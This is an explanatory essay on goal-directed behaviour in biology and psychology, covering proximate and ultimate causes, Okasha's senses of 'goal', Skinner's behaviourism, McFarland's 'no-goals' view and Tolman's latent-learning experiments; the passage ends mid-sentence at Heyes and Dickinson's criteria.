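# Do organisms have goals, or only behaviour shaped by reward?

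## Two kinds of "why", and several meanings of "goal"

Goal-directed behaviour is, roughly, behaviour aimed at an outcome, such as a rat pressing a lever to get food, a bird flying south to escape the winter, or a person writing an article. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what it means for behaviour to be aimed at an outcome. Some hold that the organism internally represents the outcome, and that wanting it helps to cause the behaviour. Others hold that talk of goals only describes behaviour shaped by past rewards within one lifetime, or by natural selection over many lifetimes. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions without noticing. Biologists have had a standard tool for spotting this confusion for more than sixty years.

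### The warbler

Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist, asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, which he considered equally legitimate. First, the warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Second, its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it migrate in response to the right signals; the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays. Third, the days had shortened enough to make the warbler ready to migrate. Fourth, a cold air mass arrived that day with northerly winds, and the drop in temperature triggered its departure.

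The shortening days and the cold front are what Mayr called proximate causes, the mechanisms or development within an individual's life that produce a behaviour. The winter famine and the inherited disposition are ultimate causes, the evolutionary reasons why a behaviour exists, above all the selection that favoured it. The two kinds of explanation do not compete, and a full account of the migration needs both.

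Famine helps explain why a warbler leaves in August only because earlier winters killed warblers that stayed and spared those that left. Next January's hunger comes too late to be a cause, although it looks like one. Mayr notes that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and that the evolutionist is asking the first. The genetic answer is harder to classify, because a bird's genes are inside it on the night it leaves, as much a part of the machinery as its hormones. Mayr counts them as ultimate causes because he is thinking of how the species came by them.

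Mayr believed that biologists had argued needlessly because they missed this distinction, and he quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb as an example. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb answered that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow, long before it could live on land. He wrote as if the experiment ruled out the adaptive explanation, but it doesn't. Thyroid hormone is how the legs grow, and life on land is part of why frogs have a mechanism for growing legs at all.

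Two years after the warbler example, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), proposed that fully understanding any behaviour requires answering four questions, about its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. "Function" here means the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) point out in *More on how and why* that Tinbergen did not group the four questions or refer to proximate and ultimate causes. Students of animal behaviour combined his questions with that distinction in the 1970s, and textbooks have mostly kept them combined.

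| Tinbergen's question | Kind of cause | Put to the warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Proximate | How do short days and a cold front get the bird into the air? |
| Development | Proximate | How does a nestling grow into a bird that responds to short days? |
| Function | Ultimate | What did leaving do for the survival and reproduction of earlier warblers? |
| Evolutionary history | Ultimate | From what non-migrating ancestors did migration arise, and by what steps? |

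Tinbergen's four questions fit the proximate/ultimate distinction well enough to be useful, but not exactly. "Ultimate" covers both function and history, yet a trait that spreads through a population by chance has a history and no function. Taborsky (2014), a behavioural ecologist, argues that the four questions are influential partly because of a misunderstanding of the purpose of Tinbergen's article.

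### Does the distinction mislead?

Laland and colleagues, the best-known recent critics of the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, made their case in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (2011). They accept that "how" and "why" questions differ, but they object to a corollary Mayr added in later writings, that an explanation of why a trait evolved need not mention how organisms develop or learn.

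Laland and colleagues regard the warbler as a convenient example. The seasons change whatever warblers do, so causation runs one way, from the environment to the organism, and a biologist can work out why migration evolved without considering how individual birds develop. In other cases causation runs both ways, which Laland and colleagues call reciprocal causation. A peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, and the preferences evolved along with the tails. Each hen's choice also depends on what she experienced while growing up, so her development is part of the selection pressure on males, and an account of the tail that omits it is incomplete. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of the soil they live in, which alters how well their water-balance organs serve them. In humans, farming and cooking have apparently favoured genes that help people digest starch.

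They add a second route, in which development limits the variants available to selection. In mammals, a shared system regulates tooth growth and allows variation only in certain directions, and much of the evolution of teeth has gone in those directions.

The evolutionary theorists Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West defended the distinction in 2011, and Laland and colleagues list them among the writers who treat failure to respect it as a sign of confusion. Human cooperation best illustrates the defenders' concern. Some researchers explain cooperation with strangers by strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate with cooperators and to punish cheats even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. West and other colleagues objected that this approach "mixes up two different questions (how and why)". Strong reciprocity is a mechanism, and a selection pressure has to exist before the mechanism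 it selects, so citing the mechanism does not explain why it evolved. The other camp replies that punishing cheats makes cheating less advantageous, so the mechanism changes the selection that acts on everybody.

The defence seems right about how strong reciprocity first appeared but wrong about what evolved afterwards. We can't explain why people evolved to punish cheats by saying that they punish cheats. But if a quick sense of shame evolved later, among people who already punished cheats, then the punishment was part of the selection pressure on shame, and an ultimate explanation of shame has to mention it.

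Given this criticism, "proximate" and "ultimate" name relations that a process can have to a particular trait, rather than two permanent classes of process. A peahen's acquired taste is a proximate cause of the choice she makes this spring, and it is also part of the ultimate explanation of the tails that peacocks will have many generations later. The criticism removes the justification for ignoring development, but both camps still accept the distinction's core claim that a finding about mechanism neither answers nor refutes a claim about selection, and vice versa. That claim is also the part of the distinction that matters most for the question of goals, because we can know which effect selection favoured a behaviour for without knowing what the animal is after, or whether it is after anything.

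### Three uses of "goal"

The word "goal" is at least as ambiguous as "why". In the survey *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) finds that the word is used in three separate debates, with a different meaning in each.

In the oldest of these meanings, used through the middle of the twentieth century, a goal is the endpoint that a process reliably reaches despite disturbance. For example, the human body keeps the water content of its blood near 90 per cent, a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, an injured salamander regrows a limb, and a tadpole becomes a frog. A process can have a goal in this sense even if nobody wants the endpoint and no brain is involved. Theorists of the period disagreed about what such processes have in common (for Mayr it was an evolved program), but they assumed that the processes formed a real class. Okasha is less sure, because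 understanding how a salmon navigates does not help explain how a salamander regrows a leg, and the examples may belong together only because they all strike human observers as purposeful.

People who study animal minds use a much stricter sense, in which a behaviour is goal-directed when it stems from a mental representation of the goal. The animal acts because it has something like a belief and something like a desire. A represented goal is an inner state that stands for an outcome and helps to cause behaviour directed at it. An insect flying towards a light has a goal in the endpoint sense but, on most accounts, no represented goal. The piping plover is a harder case. When a predator approaches its young, the bird drags a wing as if it were broken and draws the predator away, adjusting the act to where the predator is and how it moves. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the precision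 and timing of this display make sense only if the plover wants to lead the predator off.

Scholars disagree widely about which organisms have represented goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs or desires, while the botanist Anthony Trewavas calls plants intelligent and means it literally. Okasha takes a position between the two. He reasons that if inner representations cause much of what people do, then evolutionary continuity and the similarity of nervous systems give every reason to think the same is true of some other animals. He also notes that a representation need not be conscious. We can therefore distinguish a further category, the felt goal, which is a represented goal that the subject consciously experiences as wanting or intending. Evidence that a rat represents food is not by itself evidence that the rat consciously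 wants it.

Evolutionary biologists use "goal" in another sense when they treat the organism as if it were an agent whose aim is fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. They say, for example, that female rats kill their malformed pups because the mothers know the pups will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. Similarly, they say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. In Okasha's view, the bee does not really want anything, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. In this usage, "goal" means the behaviour's function.

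He still thinks that the metaphor earns its keep, because it carries a commitment that talk of functions lacks. Functions belong to traits one at a time, whereas an aim belongs to a whole animal. To speak of the animal's aim is to suppose that its traits pull the same way, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. Mostly they do. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke shows what happens when they do not. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it, and a sheep's body is where the fluke needs to be. The ant's foraging serves the ant and its climbing serves the parasite. A biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve by the whole of its behaviour would get nowhere. (Whether healthy organisms really maximise fitness is a further claim, and a contested one.)

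### Why an ultimate cause is not a final desire

A behaviour may exist because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, but it does not follow that the animal behaves that way in order to reproduce. The evolutionist's use of "goal" makes it easy to mistake this evolutionary explanation for a claim about the animal's final desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake.

A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort a crying baby may want the baby to stop being miserable, and want this for its own sake. If selection favoured parental care because children who received it lived to have children of their own, that would explain why he is the kind of creature that has this desire. It would not follow that he also wants to spread his genes, even unconsciously.

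It is just as mistaken to conclude that, because selection explains the father's behaviour, his apparent concern for the baby is an illusion or has no effect on what he does. Selection can produce an animal that wants some outcome and acts on the want, or one that responds to a chemical signal and wants nothing, as Okasha supposes of the bee. Which of these has happened in a given species is a question about proximate causes, and we cannot answer it from the fitness benefits alone.

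Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Laland and colleagues observe that some readers take "ultimate" to mean the first cause or the most important one, and that several writers prefer "distal" for this reason. The psychologist Dewsbury (1999), in *The proximate and the ultimate*, wanted biologists to reconsider both "ultimate" and "function". He traced the problem to Aristotle, who counted a thing's purpose among its causes and called it the final cause. A statue's final cause, for example, is to give pleasure. Modern biologists see no such purpose in nature at large, but Dewsbury suspected that "ultimate" has replaced the final cause and gives the same sense of closure. Mayr had tried to prevent this from the start by holding that an individual's development or behaviour can be purposive but that natural selection "is definitely not".

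### The plankton and the light

A behaviour's goal can differ from its function even when nobody would say the organism has desires. The standard example comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, and Okasha retells and corrects it. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lights. The function, he said, is to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

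According to Okasha, oxygen is unlikely to be the reason for the movement. The leading hypothesis is that it helps plankton avoid predators, and the animals respond mainly to light. Wright's point still holds after this correction. In a tank with a lamp and no fish, plankton can go on tracking the light even though this does nothing for their safety. They would reach the goal, in the endpoint sense, but the movement would not serve its function.

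Wright thought that a function could also be a later consequence of the goal, and here Okasha resists. Let a behaviour *b* bring about a goal *g*, and let *g* bring about a benefit *c*:

*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* raised the fitness of the organism's ancestors, so did *g*, because *g* led to *c*. Calling only *c* the function is therefore partly a convention about where to cut a causal chain. Goal and function are clearly distinct only when they are correlates, two things that usually occur together without one producing the other. The plankton may not fit this condition well. If their predators hunt by sight, dim light itself helps protect the plankton, which makes the example closer to a causal chain.

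### Reward, reinforcement and conditioning

Natural selection is slow, but animals also change their behaviour within a lifetime in response to what happens to them. Psychologists who study learning have their own terms for this.

A reward is something an organism will work for. Sugar water is a reward for a rat that will run through a maze to reach it. Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence makes the behaviour before it more likely. If a parent scolds a child for whining and the child then whines more, the attention has reinforced the whining, whatever the parent intended. An observer can identify reinforcement by what happens to the behaviour afterwards, without assuming anything about what the child wanted.

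In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. For example, a hungry rat gets a food pellet only if it presses a lever. In Pavlovian conditioning, the outcome follows a signal, whatever the animal does. A dog that hears a tone shortly before each feeding starts to salivate at the tone, even though salivating does not bring the food.

Instrumental and Pavlovian responses can look alike. A dog that runs to its bowl when it hears a tone seems to run in order to eat, yet it might run even if running made no difference to whether it was fed. An experimenter can tell the two apart by withholding the food whenever the animal responds. A purely instrumental response should then die away, because responding now prevents the food, but a Pavlovian response can persist, because food still follows the tone whenever the animal holds back.

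Reinforcement resembles natural selection in that consequences preserve some behaviours and eliminate others. But reinforcement happens within a single life, so "because pressing brought food before" is a proximate explanation of why a rat presses a lever. Why rats find food rewarding in the first place needs an evolutionary explanation. We can't tell from either explanation whether the rat has the pellet in mind as it presses.

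## The view that a goal is a history of reinforcement

Behaviourists answer that the rat need not have the pellet in mind. Pressing became more likely because earlier presses brought food. Behaviourists hope to explain in the same way why people post letters or hunt for lost keys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes psychological behaviourism as a research programme that explains behaviour by external stimuli, responses, learning histories and reinforcement. An observer can in principle record all of these, and none lies in the future.

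### The law of effect

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put food outside. The door opened if the cat pulled a loop of cord or worked a latch. A new cat clawed at everything and tried to squeeze out until it caught the loop by accident. Over repeated trials it escaped faster, but the improvement was gradual and uneven. Thorndike reasoned that if the cat had come to understand the loop, it would have improved suddenly. He concluded that success had strengthened one response to the box while the useless responses faded.

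According to Thorndike's law of effect, when a response to a situation leads to satisfaction, the connection between the two grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond that way again in that situation. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than feeling, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

On this account, the cat learns a connection between the box and pulling the loop, and the food is not part of what it learns. The food strengthens the connection, and the connection then makes the cat pull whether or not it expects anything to follow.

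### Selection within a lifetime

The psychologist B. F. Skinner took the comparison between reinforcement and natural selection further than anyone before him. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), he described human behaviour as the product of both natural selection, which shaped the species, and reinforcement, which shapes each person's repertoire. He included the special kinds of reinforcement that a culture maintains. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, traces the comparison to Skinner's 1953 textbook, which may contain his earliest statement of it.

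Skinner used the comparison to get rid of causes that lie in the future. He explained a spider's web by the flies that earlier spiders' webs had caught, much as Mayr explained the warbler's departure by past winters. But Skinner also applied this reasoning within a single life, where most of us would explain actions by intentions. He thought we should say that a man acts because of what followed similar actions in the past, not because of what will follow this one.

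He could produce purposeful-looking behaviour to order. To make a pigeon peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first fed it for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, then for bringing its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. A hungry bird that was used to the apparatus usually learned this in two or three minutes. The finished act looks like a single purposeful movement, although the bird needed no idea of it at the start. (The trainer did have the finished act in mind, so the demonstration shows only that the learner can do without such an idea.)

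In another experiment, Skinner gave pigeons food every fifteen seconds, whatever they were doing. The birds began turning in circles, hopping from foot to foot or bowing. Skinner thought each bird had happened to be doing something when food arrived, did it a little more often as a result, and so was more likely to be doing it when food next came. If he was right, past reinforcement alone explained the bowing, which had no effect on the food. But John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag watched pigeons more closely in 1971 and found that the birds mostly pecked in the last seconds before food. Pecking is how pigeons eat, so accidental reinforcement probably explains less of the behaviour than Skinner thought.

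Staddon kept the comparison with evolution but gave more weight to where new behaviour comes from. In *The Evolution, Development, and Modification of Behavior*, he divides the explanation of any adaptive behaviour into rules that generate variants and rules that select among them. Naming an animal's goal is then a short way of stating the selection rule. An animal can fail to do the best thing because we have misread that rule, or because it never tries the best thing and so is never rewarded for it. Staddon admits that nobody can state the selection rules for learning as explicitly as the rule of natural selection, so the comparison is less exact than Skinner made it sound.

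### A worked example

A short calculation shows how past rewards could do the work that we credit to a goal. Suppose a rat carries one number, *V*, for pressing a lever, and presses more often the higher *V* is. After each press, *V* moves a fifth of the way towards *r*, the reward that the press brought:

*V* ← *V* + 0.2(*r* − *V*)

Let a food pellet count as a reward of 1, and let *V* start at 0.

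| Press | *V* before | *r* − *V* | *V* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The last pellet contributes 0.20 to the final value, the one before it 0.16, and the earlier ones 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08. So *V* summarises a history of reinforcement in one number, with recent events counting most. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller brought equations of this form into psychology in the 1950s. Skinner would have disliked the idea of a stored value, because he held that reinforcement changes the animal without leaving a record inside it, but the equation still shows how past reinforcement can shape present behaviour, which is what he needed the history to explain.

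Suppose an experimenter takes the rat away from the lever, feeds it the same pellets and then makes it ill, so that it comes to find them disgusting. The rat has not pressed during this time, so *V* is still 0.67. If *V* alone controls pressing, the rat will press as readily as before when it returns to the lever. *V* will fall only when the rat presses and gets a pellet it no longer likes. If each of these pellets counts as a reward of 0, *V* drops to 0.54 after one press and 0.43 after two.

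Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether a rat was pressing because it wanted the pellets. After training, they make the pellets undesirable to the rat. If it was pressing because it wanted them, it should slow down even before tasting another one. The number *V* cannot produce that result, because it reflects how good the consequences of pressing were but not what they were. Adding hunger to the calculation doesn't help, since a rat that no longer wants one kind of pellet may be as hungry as ever.

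### Looking for one's glasses

People often seem to be guided by things that are not there, as when a man opens drawers and lifts magazines and says, "I am looking for my glasses." Skinner thought that this statement describes the causes of the man's movements and adds nothing to a description of the movements themselves. He considered it equivalent to saying that the man has lost his glasses, that he will stop when he finds them, or that he has found them before by doing this sort of thing.

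Skinner offered a pigeon as a simpler case. After the bird has learned to peck a spot for food, the experimenter removes the spot. The bird repeatedly returns to the same part of the wall, cocks its eye and perhaps pecks weakly. It seems to be looking for the spot, but it is repeating whatever movements used to bring the spot into view. The sight of the spot had come just before food, so it had become rewarding in itself and had strengthened those movements. Without the spot, they eventually die away.

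People can also be wrong about their own purposes. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner remarks that people can usually say what they are looking for but, like other species, may be unable to. A man walking down the street with a letter in his hand says that he is going to post it. Skinner suggested that he might keep taking this walk mainly because he has often met a certain person on it. This can be tested. If that person moves away and the man stops going out to post his letters, Skinner's explanation was better than the man's.

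The search for the glasses is harder to explain than the walk. The man might search the same drawers for his keys, but finding the keys will not end a search for the glasses, so something about his present state must determine which object will. Skinner can point to the blurred newspaper that started the search, but whatever the blur changed in the man seems to do much of what other psychologists mean by representing the glasses. Skinner's argument against future causes doesn't resolve this difficulty, because the man can think about finding his glasses before he finds them.

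### Feelings as by-products

Skinner had other reasons for refusing to explain behaviour by inner causes. We see someone eat, infer that he wanted food, and then explain the eating by the want. In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner calls such inner causes fictional and points to how easily we discover that they have "just the properties needed to account for the behavior". The complaint is fair when the eating is our only evidence for the want, but not if we can measure the want another way and use it to predict something new.

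Skinner (1989) also argues against the idea that we perceive by making inner copies of things. Something inside would have to look at the copy, and would presumably need a copy of its own, which leads to an infinite regress. That is a problem for theories that require an inner viewer, but a guided missile can steer by a map with nobody inside to read it, and a representation in a brain might work the same way.

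Skinner still accepted that people have feelings. John Watson, who founded behaviourism, had excluded mental states from science because only one person can observe them. Skinner thought that a toothache was as physical as anything else, but located where only the person who has it can detect it. He claimed that feelings are by-products. A dog bite makes a child both run from dogs and fear them, and we mistake the fear for the cause of the running because the two occur together.

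Staddon explains why it is difficult to refute Skinner's view that fear does not cause running. An experimenter can bring in a dog but cannot produce fear directly, so the dog may cause both the fear and the running. For the same reason, Skinner cannot show that the fear has no effect. Experiments on conscious intention try to overcome this problem in people. Staddon calls the question of whether beliefs and desires really exist metaphysical, and prefers to study mechanisms. Skinner's position was also partly philosophical. *About Behaviorism* (Skinner, 1974) describes behaviourism as the philosophy of a science of behaviour, not as the science itself.

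### A goal as a pattern over time

Howard Rachlin, a psychologist in Skinner's tradition, thought that behaviourists could keep the word "goal" if they stopped looking for goals inside the organism. In his 1992 paper *Teleological behaviorism*, he separated the question of how a particular act comes about from why the organism performs it. A psychology of efficient causes, which bring an act about, answers the "how" question with internal mechanisms. Rachlin wanted a psychology of final causes, in Aristotle's sense, that would answer the "why" question with external objects and goals. He counted Skinner's work among the psychologies of efficient causes, along with physiology and most cognitive psychology.

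For Rachlin, an act has a goal because of the longer pattern of behaviour it belongs to. A man swinging a hammer, for example, is driving in a nail. Over the next hour he is laying a floor, over a year he is building a house, and over many years he may be providing for his family. Each longer pattern explains the shorter ones within it. To find out whether he is providing for his family, we need to see what else he does, because a scan of his brain during one swing would not tell us.

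This view works well for commitments. Someone who turns down a drink one evening might be trying to stay sober or might just dislike the wine. Her conduct over the following months is better evidence of her goal than a passing feeling, and her friends may interpret it better than she does. The view also explains how a person can sincerely claim to have a goal and be mistaken.

Rachlin's account has trouble with goals that never become patterns of behaviour. A builder who dies on his first morning was surely building a house, and so was a neighbour who lost interest after a day, though each left only a few boards. A follower of Rachlin could cite what each man had already said and bought, or what people with similar histories usually go on to do. That may be enough to identify the goal, but it does not explain what caused either man to swing his hammer. Rachlin deliberately set that question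 aside, so his account does not rule out a represented goal as the cause.

### McFarland's animals without goals

David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist, attacked the idea of goals without relying on reinforcement. His argument opens the main debate in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989), a collection that followed a long series of Oxford seminars. The editors, a philosopher and a physiologist, put McFarland first because they suspected that many working scientists took views like his for granted without stating them.

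McFarland defined a goal-directed system strictly, as one that contains a representation of the state it is supposed to reach, compares it with the present state, and acts to reduce the difference. He argued that animals cannot work like this, because natural selection favours animals that continuously trade off the benefits and drawbacks of everything they could be doing.

A hungry bird, for example, is on its way to a berry bush. In some common unit, feeding is worth 6 to it, minus 2 for the risk, while hiding in the hedge is worth 3 with nothing subtracted. Feeding has the higher net value, 4 against 3, so the bird keeps going. Then a hawk appears and the amount subtracted for risk rises to 5. Feeding is now worth only 1, so the bird turns back. A simple goal-directed system would have kept going until it reached the berries or satisfied its hunger. The bird did neither, but turned back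 because the relative values of feeding and hiding had changed, and it may change course again if the hawk leaves.

The same contrast appears in robot design. *Tin men in pinnies*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on animals and robots, discusses two designs for a house-cleaning robot. One gives the robot the high-level goal of a clean house and leaves it to work out how to get there. The other, which may also get the house clean, gives it many simple skills and a system for reassessing, moment by moment, which one is worth using.

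*Guilty Robots* (2009), a short notice of McFarland's book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, lists the terms he later introduced for such cases. A goal-seeking system works towards an outcome without representing it, and only a goal-directed system uses a representation to guide its behaviour. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that shoots a laser at whatever looks blue. Observers assume that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but its program contains only the instruction to find blue things and shoot. McFarland claimed that animals, including people, are more like this robot than they appear.

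McFarland therefore had to explain why people feel so certain that they pursue goals, and he answered that this belief is an evolved delusion. Noble (2022), recalling the seminars in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, writes that McFarland regarded intentions as feelings that need not influence what we do.

The argument from trade-offs works against single-minded pursuit, but it proves less than McFarland wanted. The values his bird uses for feeding and hiding could be stored, like *V*, or they could come from representing what each option would lead to. In the second case, the bird has represented goals and weighs them against each other. Constant reassessment is also not always necessary. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson compared two control systems for simulated animals in a dangerous, changing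 world. She found that agents that ignored much of their surroundings while pursuing more important goals could still be very successful.

The claim that our belief in our own goals is a useful delusion is also difficult to defend. A false belief can help its owner survive only if it affects what the owner does. McFarland could say that the belief in goals affects how we talk and how we predict one another, while trade-offs control the rest of our behaviour. But McKay and Dennett later surveyed candidates for false beliefs that evolved because they were useful in themselves, and accepted only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities. To qualify, the belief that we have goals would have to be both false and useful in itself.

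### What Montefiore and Noble replied

The philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that we cannot explain the meaningful use of language without intentions. A person who warns you intends you to understand something, whereas a parrot can make the same sounds without that intention. If Montefiore is right, McFarland could not state his case without intending his readers to follow it. Montefiore and Noble use their own book as an example, noting that they say what it "is intended" to do in the first sentence of the introduction.

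McFarland could accept that people cannot avoid describing themselves as having goals, since he thought they had evolved that way. Montefiore's argument shows that the no-goals view is very hard to hold consistently about oneself, but it does not explain what makes a person's arm move, and it does not apply to animals that lack language.

The physiologist Denis Noble conceded more but still disagreed. He denied that intentions cause events in nerves, but he thought it correct to hold intentionality responsible for our actions. Nerve impulses make muscles contract, and an intention is not an additional impulse that comes before them. Noble drew on a 1967 exchange with the philosopher Charles Taylor, who had pointed out that a series of actions may form an obvious pattern even when the corresponding neural events look disordered. Someone may agree to a plan by nodding, saying yes or signing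 a form. These acts use different muscles, and we see what they have in common only when we describe them as agreeing.

Noble's other illustration is less helpful here. He recalls that the zoologist J. Z. Young, who discovered the squid's giant nerve fibre, thought equations for the nerve impulse were at too low a level to explain why the squid has the fibre. It lets the squid jet away from predators. That is a good reason to look beyond the equations, but it concerns the fibre's function, not anything the squid intends.

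The philosopher Kathy Wilkes usually sided with McFarland in the seminars, but she agreed with Noble that intentions could not be causes in the way nerve impulses are. She found it harder and harder to think of a real case in which an intentional explanation and a mechanical one competed to explain exactly the same thing. The group had also hoped to find a way to tell by observation alone whether a piece of behaviour was intentional, but Montefiore and Noble report that it did not find one.

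### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known attack on Skinner in a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. Chomsky accepted that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings in the laboratory, where the experimenter controls the light and the food pellet and can count the lever presses. He argued that Skinner applied the words to ordinary life without keeping those meanings.

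Skinner had suggested that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky asked what we should say if she remarks that it is hanging too low, clashes with the wallpaper, or reminds her of a camping trip. For each remark we can name another property and call it the stimulus, but only after we have heard the remark, so we cannot use the stimulus to predict what she will say.

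Skinner had allowed that a writer could be reinforced by effects on readers that the writer would never witness. Chomsky concluded that "reinforced by" had become a more scientific-sounding but less precise substitute for "wants", "likes" or "hopes for". He also cited latent learning, in which rats learn their way around a maze without reward, as evidence that learning does not always need reinforcement.

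Kenneth MacCorquodale, a behaviourist, published the main reply in 1970. He read *Verbal Behavior* as a hypothesis that the principles found in the laboratory also govern speech, and argued that a hypothesis is not empty just because it has yet to be tested. People can respond to the same picture with different remarks because what they say also depends on who is listening, what they have just heard and what has happened to them before. This makes their remarks hard to predict, but it does not make the theory's terms meaningless, just as "force" keeps its meaning even though a physicist cannot predict where a leaf will land in a wind.

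Behaviourists can also answer the charge of circularity. In 1950 Paul Meehl proposed that once an event has reinforced one response, we should predict that it will reinforce others. David Premack went further by identifying reinforcers in advance. In a 1959 study, he let children choose freely between playing pinball and eating sweets. Those who had mostly chosen sweets then played more pinball when it earned them sweets, and those who had preferred pinball ate more sweets when eating earned them a turn at the machine. Calling an activity a reinforcer therefore meant more than that the children liked it, because Premack could predict from their earlier choices which activity would strengthen the other.

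The behaviourist reply succeeds where somebody has made such measurements, or could make them. It is much weaker for the behaviour that most tempts us to talk about goals, which is often new to the person and may happen only once. For example, a woman making her first will won't be alive for the result. A behaviourist can point to promises she has kept and to the approval she has had for looking after her family. But unless we can measure how those events affected her, saying that she has a history of reinforcement for this adds little to saying that she wanted her children to have the house.

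## The view that a represented outcome causes the act

Edward Tolman was a behaviourist who thought that a history of reinforcement could not fully explain behaviour. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Man* (1932), he argued that a rat in a maze learns what leads to what and uses this knowledge to get what it wants. His opponents, the stimulus-response theorists, held that the rat learns only to respond to each part of the maze with a particular movement. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how the stimulus-response theorists compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements, while Tolman compared it to a map.

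Tolman may not have meant "purpose" and "expectation" as names for inner causes. He said he found purpose in the behaviour itself, because a rat keeps trying until it reaches the food and learns to reach it faster. The 2026 article *Ambivalent Tolman* treats the modern cognitive reading of these terms as an anachronism, since Tolman began by trying to repair behaviourism from within. But he also wrote early on of animals that represent the results of an act, and even the results of what they might do next, so later psychologists had some reason to claim him as a forerunner.

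### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

Those rats first found food at the end of the run on day 11, so day 12 was the first run on which they could have expected it. Their errors dropped sharply that day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the data, shows them doing as well as the rats that had eaten there every day, and Ormrod (2008) notes that they went on to do better. Another textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows that the rats that never found food improved only slightly over 17 days. Psychologists call this latent learning because the rats had learned the maze but did not show it until they had a use for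 it.

The stored-value rule from the previous section shows why reinforcement alone did not predict this. Suppose each meal moves the value of running the right way a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. By the morning of day 12, the first group has had eleven meals in the maze, so its value is 0.91. The third group has had one meal, so its value is 0.20. Under this rule, the third group should have needed many more days to catch up.

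Stimulus-response theorists had an answer. Clark Hull, the most ambitious of them, wanted to calculate the probability of every response from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts. In his later theory he multiplied these quantities. The unfed rats might have formed habits from some small reward, such as getting out of the maze, and the food might then have raised the incentive. If a rat's habit of turning correctly has a strength of 0.8 and the incentive rises from 0.1 to 1 in a day, the tendency to turn correctly rises from 0.08 to 0.8.

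This explanation fits the results, but the incentive has to affect the rat at the first turning, long before it can see or smell any food. Hull and his ally Kenneth Spence suggested that places in the maze set off a faint, conditioned version of eating, such as a twitch of the jaw. This response is not an idea of food, but in their theory it has some of the same effects on what the rat does.

A later experiment, which Dolan and Dayan also describe, is harder to explain in Hull's way. Experimenters trained two groups of thirsty rats to press a lever, one group for water and the other for a sodium solution. They then deprived both groups of salt and let them press the lever, which now delivered nothing. The rats that had earned the sodium solution pressed more. They had apparently learned during training that pressing produced something salty, although they were not short of salt at the time.

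Tolman also studied what rats do before they choose. At a junction they often hesitate and look back and forth, which he called vicarious trial and error. Rats that did this more were better learners, and they did it less as they got to know the route. Much later, neuroscientists recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire according to where the rat is. At choice points, some of these cells fired in a pattern consistent with a search through the routes ahead.

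But a rat in a maze may be using a special mechanism for handling space, or it may simply approach places it associates with food, whether or not that helps it get the food. So psychologists who wanted to know whether animals act on goals switched to experiments with levers.

### The belief and desire criteria

There was also a philosophical reason for wanting a stricter test. In the 1980s the zoologist Donald Griffin urged biologists to credit animals with conscious thought, and he collected examples of behaviour that seemed to call for it. One came from the caddis fly larva, which builds a case from rectangles of leaf. When an experimenter cut the front of a case straight, the larva cut new pieces in unusual shapes and restored the staggered edge. The psychologist Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, complained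 that such interpretations are too easy to find plausible. People also see intentions in a film of moving triangles and circles. Griffin had not explained how to recognise behaviour that should *not* be interpreted this way, and Heyes thought the same of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended talk of animal beliefs as a useful way to predict behaviour.

In 1990 Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a rule. We should explain an animal's act by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the act meets two criteria:

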